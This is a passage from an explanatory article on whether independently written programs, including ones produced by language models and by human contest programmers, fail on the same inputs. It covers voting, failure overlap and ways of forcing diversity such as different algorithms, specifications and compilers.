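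On the edge cases the average score rose to 3.39, and the share of pairs with a significant overlap rose to 72%. The researchers conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. But part of the increase comes from the larger number of tests. Two programs with identical failures score √(T − 1) on T tests, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 21. As a share of these maximums, the average rose only from 68% to 77%. The evidence is stronger for programs from the same model. The gap between their scores and those of pairs from different models grew from 0.36 to 0.78, more than the number of tests can explain, and reached 1.47 for GPT-OSS.

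The researchers also scored the similarity of program texts from 0 to 1, based on wording and underlying structure. C++ programs from different models scored 0.55 on average, and those from the same model scored 0.76. The programs differed mostly in surface features, such as names and commands, and less in the steps of the calculation. Two programs that look different may therefore still fail on the same inputs.

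### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

The study's main measure of voting is *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the reliability gain expected under failure independence that majority voting delivers. A program or a vote counts as reliable on a task only if it passes every test. The formula is

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_indep − R_single)

where R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_indep is the reliability the vote would have if they failed independently.

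For example, suppose three programs each fail 3 of a task's 30 tests. None is fully correct, so R_single is 0. If their failures were independent, the vote would fail a given test with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028. It would pass all 30 with probability 0.972³⁰, or 0.43. We would then expect about 43 fully correct votes over a hundred such tasks. If only 18 were fully correct, redundancy effectiveness would be 18/43, or 0.42.

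This is close to what the researchers found. Across all their programs, voting produced 0.43 of the expected gain with three versions and 0.44 with five. The next table shows how this fraction depends on whether the versions in a vote share a model, language or prompt. A vote counts as mixed if it includes at least two different models, languages or prompts.

| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
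|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mixed models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mixed languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Mixed prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second version, but also the least effective. All twelve models had higher redundancy effectiveness in trios that included other models' programs than in trios made up only of their own. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

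The calculation of R_indep treats all tests of a task as equally hard, so a test that most programs fail lowers the effectiveness of a vote, whatever makes the test hard. Low effectiveness therefore doesn't mean that the models copied their mistakes from a common source.

Voting among programs from different models raised reliability from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Only 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests passed all the others, so the figure of 0.88 must depend heavily on how the researchers averaged their results or which tests they included. When all the programs came from one model, reliability reached 0.92 with three and 0.94 with five. These figures are higher than for mixed models, despite the lower effectiveness of same-model voting, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so contributed more of the same-model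 votes.

No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS 120B, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model, scored 0.98 alone. The best pair, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97 when their programs voted together. Votes among five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, were less reliable than the models' individual programs, which can happen when most versions fail on the same inputs.

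The researchers advise anyone considering a vote to test the strongest single model first. This is sensible for a company that can measure its models on tasks with known answers, but less helpful to someone with a new task and no oracle, because the best model on contest problems may not be the best one for hospital records. A vote is worthwhile only if it beats the best program, whereas comparing two programs can reveal an error in the better one even if the other is weaker, provided that they don't both make the same error.

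### Different failures from one mistake

The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems to find out why they failed. In one task, a program has to work out which values on a grid are connected. Most of the 34 programs they examined for this task made the same mistake of trying to get the answer from overall quantities, such as the dimensions of the grid, without checking how the values were arranged. They did this in different ways, so they failed on different tests, and the 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure in all. Eleven of the 34 came from a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

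Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse in the 1986 programs, where unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. Together, the two findings mean that whether programs fail on the same inputs cannot be inferred from whether their mistakes are related, or vice versa. The failures matter more for checking a result. If two programs share a wrong idea but give wrong outputs on different inputs, comparing them will reveal the error. Comparison misses the error on inputs where both programs go wrong in the same way, and a small set of tests may not include any such inputs.

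In other tasks, programs failed identically for an obvious reason. One task required only one calculation, but many programs repeated an operation K times, where K was a number in the input, and ran out of time when K was large. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this problem, and the strongest models wrote none. In another task, programs crashed on the same inputs because they reserved too much memory.

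Programs that crash or never finish count fully as failures in the overlap scores and in redundancy effectiveness, but they would not mislead the manager, because they don't give her a wrong figure. Like Eckhardt and Lee's model, the measures don't distinguish matching wrong outputs from different ones. An effectiveness of 0.43 therefore shows how much shared failures limit a vote, but not how often two programs would give the same wrong answer.

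### Newer models and later studies

The models in the July study were mostly small or old. Besides those already mentioned, they included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and two more Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers left out the largest models, partly because of the cost. Ron and colleagues used much stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside smaller models such as Gemma 4. Neither study covers models released since the summer of 2026.

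Better models will make fewer mistakes, but it is hard to predict whether their remaining mistakes will be more or less alike. In the July study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, perhaps largely because the stronger models avoided simple errors that many weak models shared. Programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, so asking a strong model twice remained a weak check on its work.

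In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) used several language models in September to rewrite parts of three existing programs that keep groups of computers in agreement when some of them fail. Such systems usually work only if fewer than a third of the computers fail, or fewer than half in simpler cases, and a bug in a program that they all run can make them all fail. The models replaced up to 65% of the code. The researchers tested whether the new versions still worked and confirmed that the compiled programs differed. They did not measure whether the versions failed independently, and they call it an open question whether different models can write code with fully independent faults.

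In a preliminary trial, rewriting removed all three known bugs, one of them unpublished, although the prompts gave no hint of them. A model that starts from existing code evidently does not always repeat the code's mistakes. Three selected examples cannot show how often this happens, though, and a rewritten version may still contain faults in the parts that the model left unchanged.

The best recent evidence on whether to use one model or several comes from numerical estimates, not programs. In November, Fortuna and Bertalanič reported that the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.59, averaging thirty answers reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other models, so for this kind of question,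 a second model from a different company seems to have been little better than one from the same company. To test whether a human author would add more than another model, Almeida and colleagues combined programs from 14 language models with programs that people had written for the same tasks.

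## Language models compared and combined with human programmers

Language models learn to program from human-written code, so they may also learn people's mistakes. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers argued in June 2026 that if most existing code has the same defects, a model trained on it will reproduce them. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, replied that using several models and several programming languages makes the versions less alike, and suggested pairing Chinese models with American ones. Neither had measurements of model-written programs. Testing the argument requires a large collection of human programs for comparison, which a programming contest had already supplied.

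### What pairs of human programs achieve

The UVa Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid, publishes programming problems and automatically checks the programs people submit. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 submissions for one problem and then 89,402 programs for sixty problems.

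The single problem, called 3n+1, starts with a whole number. The program halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 3 gives a sequence of eight numbers: 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Given two numbers, the program has to find the length of the longest sequence for any starting number between them, inclusive. For 1 and 3, the answer is 8 in either order, but if 3 comes first, a program that counts up from the first number to the second checks no starting numbers and usually prints 0.

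The problem description doesn't mention that the larger number may come first. A third of the programs in the groups of first submissions that the researchers examined failed to allow for it. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), which includes this work, lists what such programs printed. Of 3,800 programs with only this fault, 3,114 printed 0, 541 printed 1 and 145 printed −1. Two of them chosen at random would print the same wrong answer 69% of the time, so comparing their outputs would often not reveal the fault.

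A few mistakes were very common, but programmers also made a great many others. The 8,069 incorrect first submissions for the 3n+1 problem behaved in 1,012 different ways.

To measure how much a second program helps, the researchers divided the failure probability of one program by that of a 1-out-of-2 pair:

R = P(one program fails) / P(both programs fail)

If both programs come from the same pool and fail independently, R is p / p², or 1/p, so p = 0.01 gives an R of 100. In general, 1/R is the probability that the second program fails on an input on which the first has failed, which is one in a hundred when R is 100.

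Most first submissions were poor, so the researchers removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated R as the average p of the remaining pool fell. For unreliable programs, R was close to 1/p, the value independence would give, but it levelled off at around 100 as the programs became more reliable. Averaged over the sixty problems, R was 68 for p between 0.001 and 0.01, and 135 for p between 0.0001 and 0.001. Independence would give 1,000 to 10,000 in the second range.

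Results for individual problems varied widely around the average. One problem asks for the last nonzero digit of a number's factorial (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The most reliable of the incorrect programs all failed on the same input, 9375, so pairing two of them did not help. The contest site accepted both 3 and 8 as the answer for that input, and van der Meulen had to write a program to find out which was right.

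### Fourteen models on three of the same problems

Almeida and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with programs written by language models. They used 3n+1 and two problems about factorials. In Factovisors, the program determines whether one number divides the factorial of another, and in Factors and Factorials, it counts how often each prime number occurs in a factorial. There were 5,000 tests each for 3n+1 and Factovisors, and 99 for Factors and Factorials.

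Five of the 14 models were commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, and nine were downloadable, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Each model received the original problem text and wrote 100 programs for every combination of language (C, C++, Java or Pascal) and temperature, at up to five temperatures, for a total of 24,800 programs per problem. The human programs came from the same contest site and dated from before people routinely used language models. The researchers kept each human author's first valid program in each language, and discarded every program that failed all the tests, whether written by a person or a model.

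They then filtered the pools as in the 2008 study and compared pairs at the same average p:

| Problem and average p | R if independent | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors, 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |
| Factors and Factorials, 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | not given |

On the 3n+1 problem, pairs of model programs did about twenty times as well as pairs of human programs, and mixed pairs did better still. On the other two problems, human pairs did better than model pairs at the value of p shown, although model pairs did better on Factovisors at p = 10⁻⁶. All the values in the table are below what independence would give, and most are far below.

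The gain came from making sure that each pair had one human program and one model program. When the researchers instead drew both programs from a single pool of all the human and model programs for 3n+1, R was only 561, because some pairs then consisted of two human programs.

### What the largest values count

A filtered pool consists almost entirely of programs that passed every test, which can make R large for a trivial reason. Suppose only one of the n programs in a pool is faulty and the calculation allows the same program to be drawn twice. The pair then fails only if both draws pick the faulty program. If the first draw picks it, the second does so with probability 1/n, so R equals n, the size of the pool.

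Several of the published values match this almost exactly:

| Pool and average p | Programs that passed every test | Reported R |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, all model programs, 10⁻⁷ | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| 3n+1, model programs in C++, 10⁻⁷ | 3,848 | 3,850 |
| Factors and Factorials, all human programs, 10⁻⁵ | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, all model programs, 10⁻⁵ | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, human programs in C, 10⁻⁵ | 896 | 897 |
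| Factors and Factorials, model programs in C, 10⁻⁵ | 383 | 384 |

The human advantage on Factors and Factorials, 2,093 to 1,206, reflects only how many perfect programs happened to be in each pool. At that level of p, about two failures remained in the whole human pool and one in the model pool, too few to show whether people or models are more likely to share a mistake. Almeida and colleagues advise caution at these extremes, where a single remaining type of fault can dominate.

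The comparison on 3n+1 at 10⁻⁴ rests on more data, since thousands of failures remained in each pool. Dividing the size of a pool by R gives the number of its programs that fail on the same test, averaged over all failures. This is about 48 of 8,000 human programs and 3.4 of 11,500 model programs, so the model programs in the filtered pool shared fewer failures. However, a single program can fail on thousands of tests, so a handful of programs may account for much of the model figure.

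Mixed pairs also look better by comparison because a pair of model programs can be the same program drawn twice, while a human program and a model program are always different. Without such repeats, R for two model programs would rise from 3,345 to about 4,700. The mixed pairs' R of 6,342 is still higher, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

### Better than independence?

In some of the filtered pools for 3n+1, human and model programs failed together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller had shown that this can happen when different inputs are hard for the two sources. In the most extreme case, which paired human programs with those of the downloadable models at p = 10⁻⁵, the reported R was over 2.9 million, compared with 100,000 under independence.

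Given the pool sizes, this number corresponds to roughly one case in which a human program and a model program failed together, among all possible pairs and all 5,000 tests. If the failures were independent, about 23 such cases would be expected. One more shared failure would have cut R by about half. Almeida and colleagues call the value deceptive and attribute it to the weakness of the downloadable models, whose scattered failures rarely coincided with those of the human programs.

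Bishop describes a clearer mechanism, found in a follow-up to the European reactor project. Two programs had faults in similar functions with a yes-or-no output. One program always gave a 1 when it failed, and the other always gave a 0. Because one of these outputs is always right, the programs could never fail on the same input. The same would happen if one of the hospital manager's programs sometimes flagged a ward unnecessarily and the other sometimes missed one it should have flagged. Their outputs would differ whenever either failed. Nobody has shown that the contest programs avoided shared failures for a similar reason.

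### The mistake that the filter removes

A program that can't handle a first number larger than the second fails most of the 3n+1 tests, so the filter removes it long before the average p falls to 10⁻⁴. The values of R in the first table therefore leave out the most common human mistake. Someone who has just received a new program can't filter it this way, because the filter requires the right answers.

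Before filtering, the human programs failed more than 20% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. That is exactly the number of tests in which the first number is larger than the second. On these tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%. Two separately drawn programs therefore both fail on such a test with these probabilities:

- two human programs: 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%
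- one human program and one from a commercial model: 0.43 × 0.025, or 1.1%
- two programs from the commercial pool: 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.06%

If someone already had a program from a commercial model, a second program from the same pool would have been a much better check on these inputs than a contest participant's first attempt. Mixed pairs did best in the filtered pools, but here the human programs were too unreliable.

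The downloadable models had trouble with the same 3,725 tests as people, which fits the argument that models pick up human mistakes. The commercial models may have avoided this trouble because they were trained on these problems. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the problems and many solutions have been online for a long time. The manager's description of her admissions file has not been online, so a commercial model may be no better than a person at noticing what she left out.

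The result was reversed on Factors and Factorials, where the commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 tests, while human programs did so on only a few. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models did not produce the exact output layout the checker expected, whether or not their calculations were right. The 2008 study had compared only the numbers in each output, ignoring commas, blank lines and added text. Some of the model failures might disappear under that rule, so performance on this problem is weak evidence of how well the models calculate.

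### Language and temperature

On 3n+1, pairing a model's C++ program with a model's Java program gave an R of 44,378 at p = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Pairing two programs from the whole model pool gave 4,790, and pairing a human C++ program with a human Java program gave 193. Independent failures would give 20,000, so the model programs in the two languages shared fewer failures than chance predicts. But each of the two pools contained fewer than a thousand failures, so the result depends heavily on a few programs. On Factovisors, pairing C++ with Java gave a higher R for human programs (817) than for model programs (349) at p = 10⁻⁴.

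The older study gives steadier results because it averaged over sixty problems. Separating programs by language creates smaller pools, which can raise R by itself, so van der Meulen and Revilla compared their results with random divisions of the same sizes. Relative to those divisions, the best combination, C with Pascal, improved R by only 13%. Pascal was also a poor choice for the models, because about two thirds of the Pascal programs they wrote for 3n+1 failed to compile or failed every test.

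Raising the temperature made the models' programs more varied but also less likely to work. On Factovisors, the number of valid programs fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. For two programs written at the same temperature, R was highest at a temperature of 1.5, reaching 3.51 on 3n+1 and 4.73 on Factovisors, but it stayed near 1.15 on Factors and Factorials.

These values are small because the pools still included the unreliable programs, which also makes them more relevant to someone who has just asked for two programs. When one program came from a model and the other from a person, R stayed at about 2.34 on 3n+1, 15.2 on Factovisors and 8.2 on Factors and Factorials, regardless of the model's temperature. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people differ in a basic way at any temperature.

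A simpler explanation is that the calculation divides the *model program's* failure probability by that of the pair. In that case, 1/R is the probability that the human program fails where the model's program has failed, and temperature has no effect on it unless it changes which inputs the model fails on. The figure for 3n+1 supports this reading, since 1/2.34 is 43%, the rate at which human programs failed on the hard tests. On this reading, the results answer the manager's question directly:

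| When a model's program fails, chance that the second also fails | Second program from a model (temperature 1.5) | Second program from a person |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 28% | 43% |
| Factovisors | 21% | 7% |
| Factors and Factorials | 87% | 12% |

A person was the better check on two of the three problems, partly because human programs failed less often on those problems to begin with. This helps with checking, but it can make R a misleading measure of how well two sources complement each other. Suppose a model's program fails on 80% of inputs and a person's on 12%, independently. Both fail on 9.6% of inputs, so R is 8.3 relative to the model's program. Relative to the person's program, R is only 1.25, because adding the model's program lowers the failure rate only from 12% to 9.6%.

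### The same model, another model or a person

Whether model-written programs are less independent than human ones depends on where the second program comes from. The 14-model study does not cover the most common case, in which someone asks the same model again. Its pools combine programs from many models, which hides mistakes that one model makes repeatedly.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of programs from ten models. One model makes a certain mistake in a quarter of its programs, and the other nine never make it. The mistake then appears in 2.5% of the pool, and two programs drawn at random both contain it 0.06% of the time. Two programs from the model that makes the mistake both contain it 6.25% of the time. Averaged over all ten models, same-model pairs share the mistake 0.625% of the time, ten times as often as pairs from the whole pool. On average, same-model pairs can never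 share a mistake less often than pairs from the whole pool, because the difference is the variance in the mistake's frequency across models, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The R of a mixed pool is therefore likely to be too optimistic for repeated samples from one model.

Ron and colleagues don't fill this gap, since each of their combinations of harness, model and language produced just one program. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared repeated attempts by one model with attempts by other models and by people in *Coding Triangle*. They took 200 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and recorded which tests each incorrect program passed and failed. Results were most similar among programs from the same model and least similar among human programs. Several models together produced more distinct patterns of failure than any one of them, but people produced even more.

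Their similarity score is hard to interpret, however. It equals 1 minus twice the share of tests that one program passes and the other fails. Two programs that each fail a different 5% of the tests differ on 10%, so they score 0.8 without sharing any failures. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, which could mean that they made the same mistakes or just that they rarely failed. The researchers didn't match the human and model-written programs for reliability, and they used models that are now old, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5.

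The evidence still suggests that *repeated samples from one model* share more failures than programs written by different people. The ranking in *Coding Triangle* agrees with the July 2026 study of twelve models, in which voting among one model's programs achieved much less of the expected gain than voting among several models' programs. Neither study gives a reliable figure for how much worse a second sample is than a second person's program.

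*Programs from different models* shared fewer failures than human programs on 3n+1, so they are not always less independent. The results for the other two problems are mixed or uninformative. Three short problems, all old and public, are too few to predict which group will do better on a new task.

*A model paired with a person* looks like the most promising combination, since it gave the highest R in nearly all the filtered comparisons. But this holds only when the programs are similarly reliable, and a careless human version can be a worse check than a second model. The human programs also date from a time when programmers worked without AI. If the manager's colleague asks a language model for help, the second program may come largely from the same source as the first.

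The missing experiment would give one new, unpublished specification to several people working without AI and to several current models, one of which would be run many times. It would compare all pairs of the resulting programs at similar reliability, without first removing the programs that fail most. It would also count how often two programs give the same wrong output, which R does not measure.

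## Making the versions differ on purpose

Most of the versions described so far differ only because different authors happened to write them. Knight and Leveson doubted that chance would produce enough variety. They pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could make every copy of a component fail at once, then change the design to remove them. Programmers might need to do something similar. Deliberately making versions differ, for example in algorithm, language or author, is usually called *forced diversity*.

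Changing one of the programs is useful only if it makes them fail on different inputs or give different wrong outputs. Whether it does depends on which shared cause of error the change removes.

### Isolating the second author

The oldest precaution is to keep the programming teams apart. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) uses the term "fault leaks" for the routes by which a mistake can reach two teams, such as casual conversations, e-mail, flawed manuals and a faulty compiler that both teams use. Under Avizienis's rules, the programming teams never communicate directly with each other, and a coordinating team answers their questions in writing. The coordinating team keeps these messages so that somebody can search for the leak if two versions have similar faults.

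To isolate the second author, the hospital manager gives them her description and the data file, but not the first program, its explanation or its output. Even without the program, the explanation may make a mistake sound reasonable ("I excluded incomplete records"). A second author who knows that the first program printed 3 nights may take their own result of 12 for an error and change a correct program to match. A coding agent also needs an empty folder and no memory of the earlier conversation, or it may find the first program by itself.

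Even then, the text around a task can push two models towards the same method. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) ran 46,535 trials on 11 programming tasks that each have several valid solutions, changing only the text around the task. In one task, mentioning a Python toolkit called functools raised the share of programs using one particular method from 17% to 83%. Irrelevant team names, project codes and colour themes shifted the choice of method by an average of 26 percentage points in five commercial models. That average probably overstates the effect, because each condition had only five runs, so a single unusual program moves the result by 20 points. In at least half of the cases, the choice of method did not shift.

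Versions written with the same project files or standing instructions can also fail together. When GPT-5 was told that it was a computer science professor, it tried an advanced method in four of five runs on one task, and all five programs failed. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same method under the same instruction and passed every time. It is therefore safer to give the second author the task without the first author's project files or standing instructions.

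Isolation prevents copied mistakes, but not the mistakes that two authors would make anyway. Removing those requires changing the work itself.

### Requiring a different algorithm

The same algorithm, or method of calculation, can be written in many ways and in any programming language. In 1834, when "computers" were people, Dionysius Lardner wrote that checking one computer against another was "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods". Avizienis calls this the first published suggestion of multi-version computing.

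As an example from arithmetic, suppose the manager wants the variance of three arrival times, which the hospital's system stores in seconds as 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003. The variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. To calculate it, one subtracts the average from each number, squares the differences, adds the squares and divides by one less than the count. The differences here are −1, 0 and 1, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1.

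A common shortcut avoids calculating the differences:

variance = [ sum of x² − (sum of x)² / n ] / (n − 1)

In exact arithmetic it gives the same answer. But the usual floating-point format keeps only about 16 significant digits, and each of these squares has 19. The first square should be 1,000,000,002,000,000,001, but the computer drops the final 1, and it loses the last digits of the other squares too. Both terms inside the brackets then come to 3,000,000,012,000,000,000, and the program prints 0.

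Rewriting this program in C, Java or Python doesn't remove the fault if the new program also uses floating-point numbers, because all three languages normally store them in the same format. Both programs would print 0. A program that subtracts the average first prints 1, and so does one that uses the shortcut with exact whole numbers, so comparing either with the original program reveals the error.

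A second algorithm can expose mistakes in logic as well. The manager's first program subtracts each patient's admission date from the discharge date, so it needs a special rule for blank discharge dates, and its author got that rule wrong. Another program could go through the year night by night, count the patients in the hospital, and divide the total by the number of admissions. This program needs no special rule for unfinished stays, because it counts every patient who is in the hospital that night. For the three patients in the earlier example, the total is 2 + 4 + 30 = 36 nights and the average is 12, while the first program prints 3.

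A different method might also have helped the launch interceptor programmers who forgot the 180-degree case when checking for points in a straight line. Testing whether the three points form a triangle of zero area covers both the 0-degree and 180-degree cases with one check.

Versions that use different algorithms can still fail in the same way. Both ways of counting nights include newborn babies if the manager forgot to exclude them, and unrelated methods can crash on the same empty ward.

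### How many algorithms models offer

Asking a language model again seldom produces a new method. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) collected correct solutions to programming-contest problems and grouped them by algorithm, using a small language model to judge whether two programs used similar logic. For example, one problem is to count the three-digit passwords that can be made from the digits 1 to N. A program that computes N × N × N uses the same algorithm as one that computes N³, but a program that lists every password and counts them uses a different one. On average, 25 correct solutions to an easy AtCoder problem contained three algorithms when people wrote them and about two when a model did.

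Even two algorithms may be an optimistic figure, because one of them may hardly ever appear. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculated an *effective number* of algorithms. If a fraction p₁ of the programs use the first algorithm, p₂ the second, and so on, it is

effective number = exp( −p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … )

The effective number of algorithms is 2 when two algorithms are equally common and 1.22 when they split 95% to 5%. GPT-4o averaged 1.22 on the easy AtCoder problems, while people averaged 2.08. At a 95-to-5 split, two programs from the same model use different algorithms less than one time in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095). Merging the solutions of several models added almost nothing to the effective number on AtCoder and somewhat more on Codeforces.

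These counts depend on a judge that can make mistakes. It classed the password formula and one of the listing programs as similar because both count the same passwords. Human reviewers accepted 91% of its decisions when the two texts were nearly alike, but only 72% when they were very different.

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) tested 24 models, some of them much newer. Their score estimates how many distinct solutions a collection contains, and ranges from 1 if all are identical to the size of the collection if all are different.

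| Source of the solutions | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| People | 14.27 |
| Most varied single model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), asked repeatedly | 4.84 |
| All 24 models pooled | 6.69 |
| One model (Gemma 4 31B), shown its earlier solutions and told to differ | 8.83 |
| Three models, each prompted for variety | 9.53 |

A score of 14 for people is hard to reconcile with the three algorithms Lee and colleagues counted. The two studies used different problems, and *DivAlgo* chose ones with clearly different human solutions, but its score also seems to reflect much finer differences. The ranking is more informative than the scores. Telling one model to avoid its earlier solutions produced more variety than adding 23 other models.

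That seems to be an argument against isolation, since the model has to see its earlier programs. But both studies compared only programs that passed their tests, so they measured how many working methods a model can produce, not whether programs using different methods fail on different inputs. A model that reads its first program may change the algorithm but repeat any misreading of the task.

The manager can get most of the benefit without showing the program if she names the method in her request ("count the occupied beds night by night"). When Narula and colleagues named an algorithm in 120 trials, the models used it in 118, allowing for differences in terminology, and every program passed. GPT-5 succeeded five times out of five with the advanced method it had failed with when playing a professor.

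Those were textbook algorithms, however. On *DivAlgo*'s contest problems, naming an approach that a model did not normally choose raised the share of solutions that used it only from 15% to 35%. So it is worth checking that the second program uses the requested method. The manager also has to know of a second method to request.

### Writing a second specification

If the manager's description is wrong, two algorithms will give the same wrong figure. Mistakes in specifications are also hard to catch in testing. Bishop reports that in an experiment at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, the specification accounted for 12 of 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In the 20-version navigation experiment, only two of the shared faults were hard to detect, and ambiguities in the specification caused both, according to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*.

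One remedy is for two people to write separate specifications from the same request. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues did this in a formal language, a notation precise enough for mathematical analysis. Ramamoorthy's team checked mathematically whether the two specifications were consistent and repaired the faults this revealed before anyone wrote a program, so they could catch a mistake before it reached either version.

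John Kelly and Avizienis gave their programmers specifications in three languages: English, a semi-formal design notation called PDL, and a formal language called OBJ. The same person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered their independence "syntactic only". Any requirement the writer misunderstood could be wrong in all three.

Translating a specification into a formal notation can still help, because a writer who has to state every case will notice some of the gaps. Bishop concludes that fairly formal notations reduced faults from incomplete or ambiguous specifications. He is less convinced by the routine use of several specifications, partly because they may not be equivalent.

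Suppose the manager asks for the average number of nights per stay, and a colleague from the same meeting asks for the average per patient. Someone admitted twice counts as two stays but one patient, so two correct programs will print different figures. That disagreement is useful because it shows that the people at the meeting had not agreed on what they wanted. Asking a language model to reword her description takes much less effort but is far less useful. If she forgot to exclude newborns, the model has no information it could use to correct the omission, and it may accidentally change the meaning of something else.

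We do not yet know how much a second specification would reduce shared failures. According to Shape of Code in June 2026, there was no known published study on whether a common specification is a major source of common mistakes. A direct test would compare pairs of programs written from the same specification with pairs in which each program has its own. Comparing the programs within either kind of pair could not reveal a mistake in the original request.

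### Restating the input

Knight and Paul Ammann took a different approach, *data diversity*, which needs only one program. Many programs fail only in special cases, and the same information can often be given to a program in several ways. They therefore ran one program on several equivalent forms of an input and compared the outputs, or tried another form when the first output was unacceptable.

They tested the second option on seven faults from the launch interceptor programs. Radar measurements are imprecise, so they moved every radar point a small distance in a random direction and ran the program again. The points lay between −40 and 40 on each axis, and the distance was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Let Q be the probability that a moved input still causes a failure when the original did. If p is the program's ordinary probability of failure, then after n retries it becomes

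P(all attempts fail) = p × E[Qⁿ]

where E[ ] is the average over the inputs that cause failures. Four of the seven faults disappeared after one retry, even at the smallest distance. The other three were more stubborn. At the largest distance, these shares of their failures remained:

| Fault | One retry | Two retries | Three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 7.1 | 26% | 11% | 3% |
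| 9.1 | 39% | 19% | 7% |

If every failing input were equally easy to escape, three retries would leave 0.87³, or 66%, of the failures from fault 6.2. The actual figure is higher because Q varies between inputs, with some failing inputs much harder to escape than others. The same effect makes separate versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The maps of failing inputs described earlier help explain the difference between faults. Fault 6.2 had the large region, and a shift of 0.1 often stayed inside it. Any of the shifts escaped the tiny region, which belonged to fault 6.3. Data diversity may therefore work best on tiny failure regions, which ordinary tests are most likely to miss.

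The results assume a perfect *acceptance test*, which recognizes every wrong output and triggers a retry. The manager has no such test, but she can compare the two outputs. If restating the input leaves the right output unchanged, the one-retry column implies that a single restatement would reveal 74% of the failures from fault 7.1, but only 13% of those from fault 6.2. Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991), in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, inserted faults into commercial programs, tried this kind of comparison on them, and concluded that it can detect errors effectively. Inserted faults may be easier to expose than a programmer's own misunderstandings.

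Moving a radar point can change the right answer, for example if three points only just fit inside a circle. The manager can restate her file exactly:

- She can shuffle the records, which would expose a program that wrongly assumes they are in date order.
- She can move every date, including the cut-off date, forward by a week, which might expose a mistake about leap years.
- She can write 31 December into each blank discharge date. Her description counts unfinished stays up to that date, so the average should stay at 12, but the faulty program prints 3 for the original file and 12 for the new one.

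Only the last of these exposes the fault in her program, and she would probably not think of it unless she already suspected the blank dates. None of them would show that she forgot to exclude newborns.

### Changing the tools underneath

Two correct programs can both fail if they depend on the same faulty tool. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, sometimes makes mistakes without warning. With one setting, a version of the widely used compiler Clang turned a short program that should print −3 into one that prints −1.

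Separately written compilers seem to share few such faults. Around 2010, testers spent about three years generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. They reported some 300 bugs but never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. Most of the bugs were deep inside the optimizer, the part of a compiler that rewrites programs to run faster. Each compiler represents programs in its own way there, so its developers face problems that other compiler developers don't. The students in the launch interceptor experiment, by contrast, all had to work out the same geometry from the same text.

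Comparing the compilers' results would not have revealed a bug that every compiler shared, and the testers left out some of the trickier parts of C. Still, compiling one program with two compilers is an easy way to check the compilers, and it doesn't require a second author.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for the same purpose. Its tool, also called Galápagos, prompts GPT-4o to rewrite a given C function in different but equivalent ways, in either C or Go. It discards any variant that does not compile or fails the project's tests. A separate program then tries to prove that each remaining variant gives the same output as the original for every possible input. The tool combines the original with the proven variants and stops the program if any of their outputs differ.

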